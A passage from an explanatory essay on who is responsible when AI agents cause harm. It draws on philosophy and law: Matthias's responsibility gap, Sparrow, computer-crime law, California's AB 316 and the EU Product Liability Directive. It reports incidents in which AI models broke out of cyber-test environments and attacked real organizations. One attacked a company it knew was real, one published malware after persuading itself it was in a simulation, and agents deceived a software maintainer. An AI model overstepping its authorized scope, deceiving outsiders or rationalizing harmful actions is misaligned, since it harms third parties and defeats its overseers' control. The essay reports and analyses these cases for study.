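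But the setup does not explain everything, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, although nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. That missing instruction is a weak excuse for deceiving a stranger, since an agent should not need to be told not to wrong people outside its task.

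### Attacks on real organizations

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organizations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

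The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it recognized that the company was real, but it attacked anyway and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
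- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, later realized that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in a later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

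Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it attacked much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the incident without the preceding context. They were much more likely than the original to read these results as signs of a real system.

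These experiments resemble Ward and colleagues' test for intention, in which an observer changes one thing and checks whether the agent's choice changes. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, making harm more likely should have deterred it. It didn't, although certainty did, so the model's belief made some difference. Mythos 5 behaved more like someone who says a gun is probably unloaded and pulls the trigger than like someone who has checked. Anthropic describes the faults it found as recklessness and biased reasoning.

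Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The research model looked best in July because it had stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its good behavior may have been luck. This supports Enoch's view that a single result is a poor guide to what an agent will do next. But a bad result can lead people to look for faults they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic ran these experiments because its models had broken into real systems, and its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehavior this serious.

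| Case | Choice | Apparent belief | Effect | Where the testers placed responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in AISI's simulation | attack software outside the test | unclear; it may have noticed the simulation | none outside the simulation | no person named; a finding about the model |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's online test | deceive a maintainer into accepting malicious code | unclear | the maintainer refused | the agent's persistence and AISI's test design |
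| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's test | attack a company | the company was real but part of the exercise | access to the company's data | first the test setup, later also the model's recklessness |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | publish a malicious package | it claimed to be in a simulation, despite strong evidence | the package ran on 15 real systems | first the test setup, later also recklessness and biased reasoning |
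| Research model in Anthropic's test | attack a company | the company was simulated, until it realized otherwise | access to the company's application | first the test setup, later also biased reasoning |

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits the company to repairing the system but leaves open who was to blame and who should pay for the damage.

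### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's operator and its manufacturer. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The owner has control over the candle because he knows what to expect from its operating instructions, which for a candle are common knowledge.

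Sometimes no one has control over a machine. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so the vehicle falls into a hole before she can react. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for this accident and that society bears the cost.

Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself and learns from pictures which kinds of ground are easy to cross. It again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing. Matthias's general argument has four steps:

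1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. This requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, and it has to make errors in order to learn.
3. Its manufacturer and its operator therefore cannot predict or control the particular things it does.
4. So neither of them can justly answer for those things.

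Matthias also thinks people will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Society therefore faces a *responsibility gap*. His nearest parallel to the disk agent is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimize the average waiting time.

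The last step is the weakest. A reckless driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even if he could not predict which one he would hit. Similarly, a manufacturer who cannot predict what an elevator will do on a given day may still know how often it strands people, and can decide whether to sell it. Matthias grants in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. He also argues that statistics do not answer the question of responsibility, because they cannot guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But a 29.2 percent rate of unrequested attacks is a reason to keep a model off the open internet, even without a guarantee about what it will do on the next run.

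The testers in 2026 also had more control than the technician on Earth. A language model's parameters do not normally change while it works on a task, so the testers could run the same model many times beforehand. They could also have watched it as it worked. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Anthropic has since found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior.

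But Matthias's problem can remain despite these precautions. Suppose the firm tests its disk agent thousands of times, restricts its permissions and monitors it closely, but the agent still deletes records that somebody needs. Everyone has done all that one could reasonably ask, so the firm is in much the same position as Williams's truck driver, who killed a child through no fault of his own. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but somebody still has to explain what happened, and the person who lost the records may still deserve compensation.

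### Holding the agent responsible

One reply to Matthias is that the agent itself should answer for what it does. It has the evidence and selects one of several options, so it comes closer than anyone else to meeting his condition of control. If Ward and colleagues are right about intention, it may even intend the result.

In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that we cannot hold a machine responsible for what it does. He reasoned that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we cannot punish a machine because it cannot suffer. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but this is more like repair than punishment.

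The law fines corporations even though they do not suffer either. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots their own legal status. But a court can take a corporation's assets, while the disk agent has none, so somebody would have to provide it with money or insurance. If its developer provided too little and owed nothing further, making the agent responsible would mainly protect the developer.

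A court would also have to decide which agent to hold responsible, a problem that Arbel and colleagues raised with their story of the copied assistant. AISI attributes 17 actions to one model, Mythos 5, but several runs of that model took them, and some of those runs used accounts that an earlier run had left behind. Each run ended before anyone could hold it to account, while a penalty on the model would also fall on every copy that was doing honest work for somebody else.

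### Developers, testers and users

Most of the remedies that AISI and Anthropic announced are changes in what people should do, such as restricting internet access and monitoring tests while they run. This suits the view that the people around an agent are responsible for it, but there are usually several of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that responsibility for failures becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex. In Anthropic's case, Irregular had built the tests and Anthropic had written the prompts. Neither knew that the machines were online, though either could have checked.

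The people responsible for the disk agent control different stages. The developer influences what the model selects, the company that wrote the harness controls how the model's commands reach the server, and the firm sets the permissions. Retraining the model to select deletion half as often would reduce the risk to the archive as much as a permission rule that blocked half of the deletions.

The size of the reduction therefore does not show who should have acted. But one party may have needed much less effort to act than the other. If the firm could have changed the rule in five minutes and the developer would have needed a month to retrain the model, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns more blame to the firm, because its alternative took less effort. The formula also accounts for what each party knew. If the developer knew that the model tended to delete archives and did not tell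 the firm, the firm had less reason to change its rule.

One could say instead that the firm accepted responsibility in advance when it let the agent act on its behalf. This is plausible in the archive case, because the firm had given the agent the power to delete folders. It is less plausible when an agent does something entirely outside its task, just as a woman who lends her brother a car to collect a sofa has not accepted responsibility for a bank robbery he commits with it.

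### Liability without anyone's intention

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. If a firm replaces an employee with software, an act that would have been an intentional wrong may no longer be intended by anyone, although the victim is no better off. Ayres and Balkin think nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used software instead of a person. They would judge the conduct by objective standards, such as whether it was reasonable, and hold responsible the people and companies that build and use the software.

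This avoids the dispute about whether software has intentions. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though employees have intentions, so a similar rule for software would make sense even if Ward and colleagues are right that software has them too. The rule is also consistent with Matthias's premise that nobody could have predicted the particular act, because compensation would not depend on finding someone who could have. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. They could compare the disk agent with a careful employee or with other software, or ask whether its developer had tested it properly, and these standards will sometimes lead to different answers.

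### What the law looks at

Computer-crime law shows why rules about intention cause trouble. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that spread much further than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, holding that the statute, as it then stood, required intent to enter the computers without authorization but not intent to cause the damage.

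The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to attack only test systems. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly broke in as OpenAI's models did would clearly be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when an agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also leaves open whether a company could be liable under the Act for what its agent did. Experts quoted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* think laws that require intent fit such cases poorly, and expect further lawsuits to settle who is liable.

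Other rules apply regardless of anyone's intention. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal ground when an agent violates a platform's terms. GitHub, which hosted the software project in AISI's test, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. Their actions on the site were the breach, regardless of what they believed and even though the maintainer refused the code.

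Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the missed deadline costs one of the firm's clients money and the client sues, the firm cannot defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision by itself. It can still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The firm can therefore use Matthias's argument about unpredictability as evidence about whether the loss was foreseeable.

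The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effects of its ability to learn after it is sold. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator could therefore not escape liability merely by pointing out that the elevator had learned its faulty behavior in the building.

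The directive would not help the firm recover its losses, though, because it allows only natural persons to claim and excludes data used for professional purposes. It could help a householder whose family photos the agent had deleted. If a permission rule had blocked the command, there would be no damage to claim for. But records of blocked commands could help someone who did lose files prove that the software was defective.

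Contract law focuses on the output. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose. If the disk agent orders a larger disk, the order is the firm's, although no human chose to place it. But if the agent orders a thousand disks, the seller may not rely on the order when the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the firm had not expected it.

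Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with such a surprise in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the court considered what that side's programmer had known, because the program could do only what he had written it to do. This approach is hard to apply to a language model such as the disk agent, since no programmer wrote a rule telling it when to order disks.

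In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travelers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer for negligent misrepresentation.

| Rule | What has to happen | Whose state of mind matters |
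|---|---|---|
| US computer-crime law | unauthorized access to a computer | the accused person or company's |
| A platform's terms of use | conduct that breaks the terms | usually nobody's |
| California's AB 316 | harm that a plaintiff blames on an AI system | depends on the claim; the system's autonomy is no defense |
| EU Product Liability Directive | damage caused by a defect | nobody's |
| UNCITRAL's model law | an action by an automated system in forming or performing a contract | both parties', if the action was unexpected |

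None of these rules holds anyone liable for an agent's choice alone. Astra's attack in the simulation harmed nobody, accessed no computer without permission and broke no contract with an outsider. The law can respond to such a choice only through duties that apply before any harm occurs. After the incidents of July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would impose such a duty. According to the Center for AI Safety, it would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems. A developer could therefore violate it even if none of its agents had chosen anything.
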